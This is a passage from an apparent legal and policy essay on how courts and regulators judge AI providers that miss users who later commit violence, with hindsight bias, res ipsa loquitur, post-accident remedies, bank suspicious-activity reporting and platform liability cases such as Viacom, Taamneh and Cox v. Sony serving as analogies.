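Sanchirico explains the reasoning with a proposed experiment. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, shows one ball from it to the first group in private, and puts it back. The second group should think there is a 50% chance that the first group saw red. Then the experimenter draws another ball from the same urn in front of everybody, and it is red. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so the second group should raise its estimate to 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The later draw is evidence of what the first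 group saw, even though it could not have affected it.

If red stands for danger, the first group represents the provider's reviewers and the second represents the jurors. The killing is evidence that the reviewers probably saw something worrying, so it would be odd for a juror to ignore it.

In the drawbridge trial, one of the main experiments on hindsight in court, students who knew about the flood were more likely to think the city needed an operator. Sanchirico points out that the city had built the bridge and operated it for months, so students could reasonably suppose that it knew more about the danger than the witnesses told them. Part of the difference may therefore have been sound inference rather than hindsight bias. This criticism does not apply to Fischhoff's experiments. Estimates of the outcome's likelihood rose there too, although nobody had private knowledge for the outcome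 to reveal.

Sanchirico does not deny that hindsight bias exists, and jurors may make the rational adjustment and then go well beyond it. No experiment has yet shown how much of jurors' adjustment in a negligence case is rational and how much is bias.

### When the records are open

The argument depends on jurors lacking information the defendant had. Sanchirico treats the outcome as a proxy for that information, so the outcome adds nothing once the court has the information from another source.

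Judges disagreed over this in *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 case that Wittlin discusses. A police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search then found no weapon. The majority held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved, which was in dispute. The dissenters had the better argument on Wittlin's approach, because an unarmed man is less likely to reach as if for a gun.

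A chat log records exactly what the user wrote, so a jury doesn't need to infer that from the killing. The jury may need the killing as evidence of things the log leaves out, such as whether a reviewer opened the whole conversation or just the flagged line, how long the flag waited, and whether managers pressed staff to close cases quickly. The jury has less to infer when the provider hands over its review notes, staffing figures and thresholds.

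When the level of risk is already known, the harm that followed cannot show that the risk was unacceptable. Wittlin gives the example of a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. The chance of losing is 52.6%, and whether the bet was prudent does not depend on where the ball lands. Suppose everyone agreed about what a provider's reviewers had read, and agreed that users just below the referral threshold go on to attack in one of every 10,000 cases. A juror would still have to decide whether the provider may take that risk, and knowing that one of those attacks killed somebody's child would not help the juror decide.

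In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Hedden objects to drawing the line there because even a juror who has all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone who can't remember a step in a statistical calculation, and so doesn't know whether exposure to a chemical gives a person a 99.9% or a 0.1% chance of cancer. If the exposed person then gets cancer, the higher figure is much more likely to be right. A juror with a complete chat log may be just as unsure whether such a log means a 1-in-10 or a 1-in-1,000 chance of violence. By Hedden's reasoning, the attack would be 100-to-1 evidence for the higher figure.

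That would be a strong argument for plaintiffs if the log were the only one of its kind. But suppose that 5,000 users wrote similar things that year. At 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of them would attack is over 99%, and at 1 in 10 it is practically 100%. At least one attack was likely either way, so knowing that one happened doesn't help the juror choose between the figures. At 1 in 10 there would also have been about 500 attacks, which people would have noticed. Hedden is right that full disclosure doesn't make the outcome irrelevant in principle. For a large provider, though, a count of similar users and how many of them attacked would be far better evidence than the one case that reached court.

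Jurors also weaken the incentive to be careful if they keep treating the harm as evidence of poor monitoring after the records have settled the facts. Posner shows that the deterrent effect of punishment depends on how much more likely the guilty are to be punished than the innocent. A provider gains from careful monitoring only if it makes the provider less likely to lose in court.

### Res ipsa loquitur

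Courts allow juries to infer negligence from some accidents under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). It goes back to *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863 about a pedestrian hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window. The accident was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels seldom fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

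Under the usual American test, the accident must be of a kind that "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence". Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, showed that this wording can mislead. Even if careful people rarely have a certain kind of accident, they may still have most of those accidents because they far outnumber careless people. In the first row of the table, adequate monitoring catches four attackers in five, so a miss does not ordinarily occur, but adequate providers still account for 69% of the misses.

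The better courts ask whether a given kind of injury, when it occurs, is more likely the result of negligence than of something else. In *Brannon v. Wood*, a man had a tumour removed near his spine and was left paralysed by emergency measures to stop the bleeding. The Oregon Supreme Court refused to apply res ipsa loquitur because nobody had shown that negligence was the more likely cause of such an injury.

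A claim that a provider missed a killer would probably fail that test. It would also have trouble meeting a further requirement, that the evidence sufficiently rule out other responsible causes, including the conduct of third persons. The killer is a third person, and the police or the gun's owner may be too. Dillbary (2020) warns in *Multiple Causes and Stacked Inferences* that applying the doctrine where several people's conduct contributed can damage their incentives to take precautions.

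Narrower failures fit the doctrine better. Wittlin contrasts a surgical sponge left inside a patient with a fatal heart attack after surgery. The sponge may do less harm, but it is much stronger evidence of malpractice, since careful surgical teams hardly ever leave one behind. The equivalent for a provider might be failing to call the police after a reviewer decided to. The number of deaths is weak evidence about monitoring, even though Wittlin argues that worse outcomes are usually stronger evidence of fault, as when a supposedly safe investment loses 99% of its value instead of 2%. How many people a gunman kills depends mostly on his weapon and on who is in the building, and hardly at all on how carefully somebody read his messages months earlier.

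Plaintiffs may not need res ipsa loquitur to argue that the harm itself is evidence of poor monitoring. Kahn and Lopatka observe in *Res Ipsa Loquitur* that in practice the doctrine just lets jurors rely on circumstantial evidence, which ordinary jury instructions already allow. Its main use is to get a case to the jury when the plaintiff can't identify the particular careless act.

Someone suing an AI provider may struggle to prove that its monitoring was poor, because the provider holds nearly all the records. Res ipsa loquitur, which allows an inference of negligence from the accident itself, developed when plaintiffs could not force defendants to hand over documents, and early courts often reserved it for plaintiffs who had no other evidence. Plaintiffs can now demand documents before trial, and most courts no longer require that the defendant know more than the plaintiff about what happened.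 Wittlin thinks the original reasoning still holds, because a defendant who faces an inference from the accident has a reason to produce any evidence that would rebut it.

Kaye mentions a similar argument about air crashes. Even if aircraft often crashed without anybody's negligence, a court might still allow an inference of negligence from a crash, to encourage airlines to fit recorders that could survive one. The equivalent for AI providers would be a note, written at the time, of why a reviewer dismissed a flag. A company that keeps such notes can show the jury what its staff were thinking. If it keeps none, the jury has little besides the killing to go on, and the company can hardly complain when jurors treat the killing as evidence of poor monitoring.

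### Improvements made after the harm

Companies often change their procedures after a disaster, and jurors may take the change as an admission of fault. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using changes that would have made the earlier injury less likely to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. Plaintiffs can use them for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If an OpenAI executive testified that the company had no workable way to refer users like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, the plaintiffs could cite its revised protocol in response.

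The rule has two justifications: companies would hesitate to fix a danger if the repair could be used against them, and a repair is poor evidence of earlier fault. Quoting an English judge from 1869, the committee that drafted the rule rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

Wittlin notes that a later precaution is not itself an outcome, but it may show either that the defendant already knew the precaution was necessary or only that the defendant revised its estimate of the risk after the accident. In the second case, a jury that treated the new policy as proof that the old one was careless would be relying on the defendant's hindsight as well as its own.

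Rule 407 leaves gaps that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could use. It covers only measures taken after the injury, so any changes OpenAI made to its criteria before February 2026 fall outside it. Many federal courts also hold that a company's investigation of an accident is not a remedial measure, even if the repairs that follow are. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the banned account is partly a finding about the past and partly a description of the new policy, so a judge could reasonably admit or exclude it. If the cases move to British Columbia, the federal rule will not apply.

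### Judging conduct by later knowledge

Under negligence law, liability depends on what the defendant could have known at the time. Some courts have used a different approach for defective products, which matters because the families in the April 2026 suits also claim that ChatGPT was a defective product. In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, Ben-Shahar wrote in the late 1990s that courts deciding whether a design was unreasonably dangerous often admitted information gained from years of use, even if no scientist had it when the company made the product. He called the doctrine unsettled and gave asbestos as the prominent example.

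In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's supreme court refused to let asbestos companies argue in their defence that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. Two years later, in a drug case, the court limited that ruling to its circumstances and allowed the defence, but required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been reasonably available. Applying this compromise to AI providers has some appeal, because it would judge them by what they could reasonably have known at the time and put the burden of proof on them, since they hold the records.

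The argument for judging companies by later knowledge is that it gives them a reason to look for dangers early, before the courts learn of them. But a company can't take precautions against a danger that no research would have revealed, and it may respond to the liability by selling less or charging more. This problem would soon come up with chatbots. Researchers may learn a great deal in the next few years about which conversations precede violence, and a jury in 2029 could find it hard to believe that nobody knew this in 2025.

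Later knowledge can also make old conduct look better. Suppose that in 2025 a provider let software report users to the police without human review, when every careful company had a person read the conversation first. The software reports a harmless user, who spends a month in jail. By the time of the trial, studies have shown that the software makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers, and the industry has adopted it. *Ex-post right, ex-ante wrong* (2014), an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that defendants in this position should still be liable, because their conduct was unreasonable when they chose it. The article's example is a doctor whose treatment was negligent when she gave it but is considered reasonable by the time of trial.

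The article found no reported case of a plaintiff suing over conduct that was unreasonable at the time but looks reasonable now, though it found many over conduct that was reasonable at the time but looks unreasonable now. It attributes the gap to plaintiffs and their lawyers mistakenly believing that conduct that looks reasonable at trial is legally reasonable. The argument for liability follows from the ex ante standard, under which later knowledge can't make a careful provider liable and so shouldn't excuse a careless one.

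The article goes further and proposes that, in certain cases, a defendant should be liable if the conduct was wrong by either standard. Applied to AI monitoring, this would bring back the problem that the ex ante standard exists to prevent, because a provider that made a sensible decision in 2025 would have to pay on the basis of what people had learned by 2029.

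## How are banks judged when they miss suspicious transactions?

American banks have long monitored customers for signs of crime, and they have always missed some of it. Government examiners mostly judge how a bank makes its decisions, not whether a particular decision turned out badly. Victims who sue a bank usually have to prove much more than carelessness. In Britain, many victims of fraud can now get their money back without proving that the bank did anything wrong.

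### What American banks must report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to help the government detect money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, administers the Act and collects the banks' reports.

The federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to file after detecting the relevant facts. In an urgent case it must also telephone the police immediately.

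The phrase "has reason to suspect" is as open to hindsight bias as "should determine" in the *Tarasoff* rule for therapists. Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash every week. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so the owner may be staying under the limit on purpose, which is a crime called structuring. Or the café may take in about that much. If the police later arrest the owner for selling drugs, the deposits will look like obvious structuring.

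FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance on suspicious activity reports in October 2025. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that a bank need not report possible structuring unless it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the report required for large cash transactions.

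A bank that reports the café owner is safe from lawsuits over the report, even if the owner is innocent. Federal law gives banks a safe harbour, a rule that shields a defendant who met conditions fixed in advance. The bank must keep the report secret from the customer and refuse to produce it even under subpoena. The owner will probably never learn of it, and a victim's lawyer can't use it to prove what the bank suspected, though the lawyer may be able to get the underlying transaction records.

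### Why examiners look at the process

Bank examiners work from a manual published by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which banking regulators coordinate their inspections. In the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the regulators accept that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. They call the decision to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) "an inherently subjective judgment" and tell examiners to assess whether the bank has an effective process for making that decision, "not individual SAR decisions."

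Under the manual, examiners should not criticise a bank for a single missed report if it had an established process, followed it, and decided not to report, unless the failure was "significant or accompanied by evidence of bad faith". Bad faith depends on what the staff intended at the time. "Significant" is more open to hindsight, because the same missed report will seem far more significant if the customer turned out to be financing terrorists than if they turned out to be a tax cheat.

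The FFIEC also distinguishes an alert from a suspicion. A bank's software may flag a large deposit that turns out to be an inheritance, so the 30 days start when a review gives the bank reason to think the transaction is suspicious, not when the alert appears. Without that distinction, an examiner who knew about a crime could treat every earlier alert as a warning that the bank ignored.

Examiners also choose a sample of the bank's decisions. Unlike a lawsuit, this review includes decisions that no known crime followed. An examiner who reads fifty decisions not to report can see how the bank usually treats a worrying customer.

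Judging banks by their process would be too lenient if it only meant checking that staff had followed the rules. The FFIEC manual partly addresses this by requiring banks to justify the rules as well. Managers must be able to explain the thresholds that trigger alerts, and somebody independent must test whether the system detects what it should. Under the manual, banks also should not set the volume of alerts "solely to meet existing staffing levels". An AI provider that raised the threshold on its classifier because its review team was too small would fail to meet that standard, whether or not any user had hurt anyone.

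The October 2025 guidance may have made the process harder to examine, because regulators told banks that they did not have to document a decision not to report. The manual told banks to record such decisions and their reasons, and the American law firm Davis Polk noted that it would need updating to match the guidance. In *New SAR guidance*, the accounting firm Wipfli contrasted the new advice with the many penalties that had required banks to improve these records.

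A bank that drops the paperwork saves time on thousands of trivial alerts, but like an AI provider without review notes, it has little to show a court that already knows the outcome.

### TD Bank and the failures of whole systems

In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act. It agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, TD left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Its automated monitoring did not cover most cheques or any domestic transfers through the main American clearing network. Executives also kept spending on compliance flat while the bank grew.

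Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. The largest was run by a man who bribed staff with gift cards and bought bank cheques with bags of cash. Two employees recognized this as money laundering without hindsight. In February 2021, one of them saw more than $1 million of these purchases in a day and asked how that was not money laundering. The other answered, "oh it 100% is".

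An examiner could have found the gap in TD's monitoring in 2019 without knowing about any of the launderers. A system failure like this is much easier to judge fairly than a single miss, because whether a missing control is careless doesn't depend on which criminals use it. If a bank overlooks one customer, the omission may look careless mostly because the customer was later convicted.

The 92% figure still needs context, because many transactions carry little risk. A large employer's monthly payments to its staff need less scrutiny than a large cash deposit. TD's internal warnings and frozen budgets are better evidence of carelessness than the percentage. For an AI provider, similar evidence might be a category of flags that nobody read for months, or a classifier that staff had warned was missing obvious threats. A large share of conversations that no software checked would probably be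 weaker evidence.

Regulators have continued to punish these failures. In October 2026 the Treasury fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, its third-largest penalty ever (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026, *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*). The bank admitted that it had wilfully violated the Act. It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time (*Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion*, 2026). In a 2024 order, the OCC, which regulates national banks, blamed another reporting breakdown partly on a "systemic failure" to set appropriate monitoring thresholds.

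The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the brokerage Merrill Lynch $7.5 million for failing to file reports of suspicious transactions. Software grouped Merrill's alerts and gave each group a risk score, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. AI providers could rank flagged accounts the same way, and an investigator could ask why a provider chose its cut-off score.

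A system failure is even easier to judge when the company had already been warned about the same weakness. UBS Financial Services, a broker, paid FinCEN $14.5 million in 2018, partly because its automated system monitored foreign currency transfers poorly. It promised to fix the problem but then failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 such transfers, worth over $10 billion, according to the law firm Troutman. FinCEN fined UBS another $125 million in August 2026. Because a regulator had already told UBS about the problem, nobody judging the second failure had to guess whether the company could have foreseen it.

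Hindsight can affect the investigation of a system too. Regulators often order a bank to search its old transactions for ones it should have reported. The reviewers know that the monitoring was poor and are looking for misses, like the radiologists who re-read old mammograms after a cancer diagnosis. Their count of missed reports may be too high, even if the bank's system was bad.

American regulators now want to write the distinction between a system failure and a single miss into their rules. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed rewriting the requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Under the proposal, a programme could be effective without preventing every minor misuse, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* explains that enforcement would generally be for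 "significant or systemic" failures to carry out a programme.

The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July 2026, contrasting "significant or systemic" failures with "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). These were still proposals in late October. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed another rule, on the checks that banks make on their customers, and the FDIC (2026), also a banking regulator, welcomed it. The "significant or systemic" standard is an improvement for banks with good systems, but the word "significant" could allow hindsight to affect judgments here, as it does in the manual.

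### Why heavy penalties can make reports less useful

Banks may face large penalties for failing to report a guilty customer but can't be sued for reporting an innocent one, so they began reporting more. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* says bankers complained in the mid-2000s that prosecutors were "criminalizing" reporting mistakes. The Justice Department responded by requiring its headquarters to approve prosecutions under the Bank Secrecy Act.

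The economist Előd Takáts (2011) explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* how very high fines can make banks' reports less useful. In his model, a bank watches its customers, forms an uncertain opinion of each and chooses whether to report them. The government can't see the bank's opinion, only whether it filed a report, and has limited resources to investigate. If the fine for missing a launderer is low, the bank reports too few people or stops watching carefully. If the fine is very high, the bank reports customers it barely suspects. The government then can't tell which reports matter, and if the bank reported everybody, its reports would give the government no information.

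Suppose a report costs a bank $100 to prepare. The bank will file one whenever the expected penalty for missing a launderer, multiplied by the chance that the customer is one, is more than $100. Suppose the bank has 1,000 customers with a 20% chance of being launderers, 10,000 with a 3% chance and 200,000 with a 0.2% chance. The police can investigate 1,000 reports, and they choose them at random because the reports look alike.

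| Expected penalty for a missed launderer | Bank reports anyone above | Reports | Launderers reported | Launderers the police find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 11,000 | 500 | 45 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 211,000 | 900 | 4 |

In Takáts's model, the highest penalty makes the bank report 900 launderers instead of 200, and the police catch four. Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would bear some of the cost of reports they file just in case. He found that American money laundering prosecutions fell after penalties and reports increased in the early 2000s. That fits the model, though prosecutors may also have had other priorities after September 2001.

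Hindsight bias would add to the problem even if regulators set a sensible standard. Suppose a regulator intends to punish a bank only for missing customers who had at least a 10% chance of being launderers. If knowing the outcome doubles the odds in the examiner's mind, as it roughly did on average in Fischhoff's experiments, a customer whose real chance was just over 5% will seem to meet the standard. A bank that expects this will start reporting at 5%, even if no biased examiner ever fines it.

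American banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (about 13,000 a day) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby group, the police followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The banks have an interest in showing that the work is wasteful, but they were well placed to count the inquiries they received.

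Investigators use the reports more than that figure shows, because they can search them without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in the year. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, 88.6% of new cases had at least one filing under the Act linked to the main suspect, though these included routine reports of large cash transactions. Only 11.7% of new cases started from a filing. Banks' reports seem much more useful for building a case against an existing suspect than for finding a new one.

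The objection to defensive reporting by banks is weaker when people search the reports by name, because a million reports about other people do little to hinder the search. The model fits best when the government has to read each report and decide whether to act on it.

Hindsight also makes the 88.6% look more impressive than it is. It comes from looking back for reports about people already under criminal investigation, and doesn't count the harmless customers who were also reported. The FBI suspects in the five crime programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports during the year, around 0.4% of the number that banks and others filed. Other agencies use the reports too, so the true share that concerns a suspect must be higher, but FinCEN gives no figure for how many reports were useful to anyone.

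### Madoff's and Epstein's victims sue the banks

Bank examinations and fines don't directly compensate victims, who usually have to sue. Bernard Madoff, who ran a vast fraud by paying old investors with new investors' money, kept his main account at JPMorgan Chase. MLSMK Investments, which had sent Madoff about $12.8 million in the weeks before his arrest in December 2008, sued JPMorgan for negligence and for assisting the fraud. Federal courts in New York dismissed the case.

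The courts applied two rules that would matter in AI cases. A bank generally owes no duty to protect non-customers from a customer's fraud. And a claim for assisting a fraud requires actual knowledge, so red flags that would have alerted a reasonable observer are not enough.

Requiring actual knowledge largely removes the hindsight problem, as the word "determines" does in *Tarasoff*. But it also protects a bank that was careless or avoided asking questions. OpenAI would benefit from the first rule because the Tumbler Ridge victims were not its users. However, their allegation that its investigators had identified a credible threat would help prove actual knowledge.

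Prosecutors were more successful than the investors. To avoid prosecution under the Bank Secrecy Act, JPMorgan agreed in January 2014 to pay $1.7 billion to compensate Madoff's victims. A British unit of the bank had told authorities there in October 2008 that Madoff's returns seemed "too good to be true", but nobody at the bank filed a report in the United States. That evidence dated from before the fraud collapsed, so it did not depend on hindsight. JPMorgan also paid about $540 million to settle private claims, even though a court had dismissed most of the largest one.

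Women abused by the financier Jeffrey Epstein got further in court than the investors in Madoff's fraud, who had to prove actual knowledge. In 2023 Judge Jed Rakoff allowed claims against JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank to go ahead, including one for negligence. A federal sex trafficking law helped the women because it covers anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" was trafficking people. Congress had written a standard close to negligence into that law.

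JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank settled claims over their dealings with Jeffrey Epstein for $290 million and $75 million, without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided what the bankers should have noticed. Epstein was a JPMorgan client from 1998 to 2013 and pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting a minor for prostitution. Without hindsight, it is much easier to criticise JPMorgan for keeping him as a client after that conviction than for handling his money in 1998.

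A lawyer for the US Virgin Islands, which also sued JPMorgan, told the court that after Epstein died in 2019, the bank reported more than $1 billion of his transactions as suspicious. The transactions may have looked suspicious all along, or only once everyone knew who he was.

### Fraud victims in Britain

British courts developed a duty for banks to stop some suspicious payments in *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, decided in 1988. Barclays had lent money to a company, whose chairman ordered the bank to pay out most of the loan and stole the money. The judge held that a bank must not carry out a payment order when it has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent is using the order to steal from the customer. Barclays won because, on what it knew at the time, it had no such grounds. No claimant won under this duty until 2019, when the Supreme Court held that the brokerage Daiwa had to compensate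 a company for about $204 million paid out on its owner's orders.

In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp that she was helping an official investigation. Barclays sent £700,000 of her and her husband's savings to accounts in the United Arab Emirates after she confirmed that she wanted the payments made. She argued that the bank should have recognised the signs of fraud.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). The *Quincecare* duty applies when an agent misuses a customer's account, because the customer has not really authorised the payment, but Philipp had authorised hers. The bank's basic duty was to carry out her instructions, and it had no duty to question whether a genuine instruction was wise. She could still pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money. The judges said regulators and Parliament should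 decide whether banks should reimburse such victims.

By then the Payment Systems Regulator was already working on reimbursement rules. Since 7 October 2024, it has required British banks and payment companies to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money to another British account. The limit is £85,000 a claim, and the victim should normally get the money within five business days. The bank that sent the money and the one that received it split the cost equally. Philipp's case would not have qualified because her money went abroad.

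A victim no longer has to prove that a bank should have spotted the fraud, so hindsight about what the bank should have noticed does not affect the claim. Hindsight can still affect how people judge the victim, because a bank can refuse to pay a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring its specific warning about the payment. Once everybody knows that the "investigator" was a thief, the warning will seem impossible to miss. The regulator limits this risk by making the bank prove gross negligence and by not applying the exception to vulnerable customers.

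### Applying the banks' rules to AI providers

The bank examiners' method would suit AI providers because a provider's flags resemble a bank's alerts. An examiner could read a sample of dismissed flags without knowing which users, if any, had later hurt somebody. The examiner could also fault a provider for inadequate staffing, badly set thresholds or unread queues, even if no disaster had happened. One overlooked user would then be weaker evidence of carelessness than a gap in monitoring that staff had known about for a year.

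But American banks have examiners with a legal right to read their files, and AI providers have no equivalent, so no outsider can currently draw such a sample from theirs.

Banks also work with more easily checked facts than AI providers do. A transaction has an amount, a date and a destination, so a rule fixed in advance can determine how a bank handles $10,001 in cash. A user's sentence about killing someone might be a plan, a joke or a line of dialogue. Banks must verify who their customers are and learn what kind of activity to expect from them, while a provider may know little more about a user than an email address. Banks can also ask the café owner where the cash comes from. Morrison Foerster reported that regulators reminded banks in September 2026 that the secrecy rule allows such questions.

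FinCEN collects banks' reports in a database, where they stay useful for years. AI providers have no such agency to report to, apart from the clearing house for child abuse material. They send a report of a threat to whichever police force seems responsible, possibly in another country, and the report is of little use after the attack. An officer has to decide quickly whether to visit the person, so many weak reports would do more damage in police referrals than in a bank database that investigators search by name. Takáts's model may therefore describe referrals by AI providers better than it describes the bank reports he wrote it for.

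An AI provider's wrong report could also do more harm to the person reported than a bank's. A bank's mistaken report usually sits in a database, though the customer may lose an account. A mistaken referral for violence can bring armed officers to someone's door because of something they wrote in private. Copying the banks' safe harbour in full would leave that person with no claim against a provider that reported them carelessly, while the provider would still face lawsuits over killers it missed.

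## How are online platforms judged when they miss illegal use?

American banks must look for customers who may be breaking the law, but American online platforms mostly don't have to. When a platform misses illegal use, courts usually ask what it knew, not what it should have known. As in the fraud victims' suits against banks, this means hindsight has little effect on the judgment, but it also lets a platform protect itself by not looking for illegal use.

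### Actual knowledge and red flags

The most detailed rules come from copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) gives a safe harbour to sites that store what their users upload. To keep it, a site must promptly remove infringing material once it has actual knowledge of the infringement or is aware of facts that make it "apparent". Lawyers call awareness of such facts red-flag knowledge. The site does not have to monitor its service or search for infringement.

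In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit largely kept the word "apparent" in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act from becoming a test of what a site should have noticed. Viacom had sued over about 79,000 clips from its films and television programmes. YouTube employees had estimated that at least three quarters of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that such estimates were not enough by themselves to show that infringement was apparent, because they didn't identify any particular clip.

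Under *Viacom*, a site has actual knowledge if it knew that a specific clip infringed copyright. It has red-flag knowledge if it knew facts that would have made it obvious to a reasonable person that a specific clip infringed. Hindsight can still affect a court's judgment of what was obvious, but the court can consider only facts the site already knew.

The Second Circuit sent Viacom v. YouTube back to the trial court partly because of the YouTube founders' emails. In 2005 one founder wrote that they could take down a CNN clip of the space shuttle once the site was better known. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled the following year.

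In *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2016), the Second Circuit held that watching a video containing a well-known song did not prove that a Vimeo employee had red-flag knowledge. The employee might have seen only a few seconds, been checking for something else, or not known whether the uploader had permission. The court ruled for Vimeo again in 2025.

The same caution would help in judging an AI provider's reviewers. Suppose software flags a possible scam in a long conversation, and a reviewer reads only the flagged part. If the user later shoots somebody, a juror may assume that the reviewer also saw a threat three pages further down. Under the reasoning in *Vimeo*, the plaintiff would have to prove that the reviewer read that page.

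### Knowing that some users break the law

Trademark law has a looser test on paper. A company is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows or "has reason to know" is infringing a trademark, wording similar to that of the banks' reporting rule. The jeweller Tiffany relied on this test in suing eBay over counterfeit silver. Tiffany had bought jewellery on the site and found that about three quarters of it was fake. The trial judge thought the survey was flawed, but accepted that a significant portion of the jewellery was counterfeit and that eBay knew some of it might be.

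eBay still won. In 2010 the Second Circuit held that general knowledge of counterfeiting was not enough, and that eBay had to know which listings were fake. It had removed the listings that Tiffany reported. Every large AI provider likewise knows that a few of its users are planning crimes, and on the reasoning in *Tiffany* that knowledge would not make it liable for any particular one.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in a case about violence, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman had killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017, and the Islamic State claimed the attack. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, arguing that they knew the group used their sites and did too little to remove it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that aiding a crime means consciously and culpably taking part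 in it to help it succeed, and that the platforms had treated the group's accounts like everyone else's.

*Taamneh* helps AI providers less than it may seem to. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used any of the three sites, whereas the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's staff read the killer's own messages. The justices also said the family had identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering they were using a service illegally, but allowed that such a duty might exist in some situations. The Tumbler Ridge cases raise a similar question.

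### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that even specific knowledge of illegal use is not always enough to make a provider liable. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and a subscriber with 13 notices could lose service altogether. In that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, a jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

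The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a company that provides a service is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. Plaintiffs can prove that intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. According to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions that based liability on knowledge. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes slightly more cautiously that the majority "seemingly" rejected the older test of knowledge plus a material contribution.

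Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule much too broad. Under it, she wrote, a company could sell a connection without liability to a customer who said his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy. The DMCA's safe harbour was meant to reward internet companies for acting against repeat infringers, but Cox's own lawyer conceded that it would no longer benefit them.

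Sotomayor would have let plaintiffs use the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, but she found that Cox knew too little to be liable under it. Each notice Cox received identified an internet connection, which might serve a family, a café or thousands of customers of a smaller internet provider, so Cox could not tell who had shared the music.

An AI provider usually knows much more than Cox did, because it has the user's account and the user's own words. But it can know what a user wrote without knowing what the user will do. Sotomayor's example of knowledge that amounts to intent was a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone. In the earlier worked example, even the users whom reviewers judged serious had only a 2.9% chance of attacking anyone.

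*Cox* doesn't decide the negligence suits against OpenAI, because it concerns liability for someone else's copyright infringement, while the families accuse OpenAI of its own carelessness. OpenAI's lawyers can still cite it as a sign that the justices are reluctant to hold general services liable for what their customers do.

### Duties that begin with a discovery

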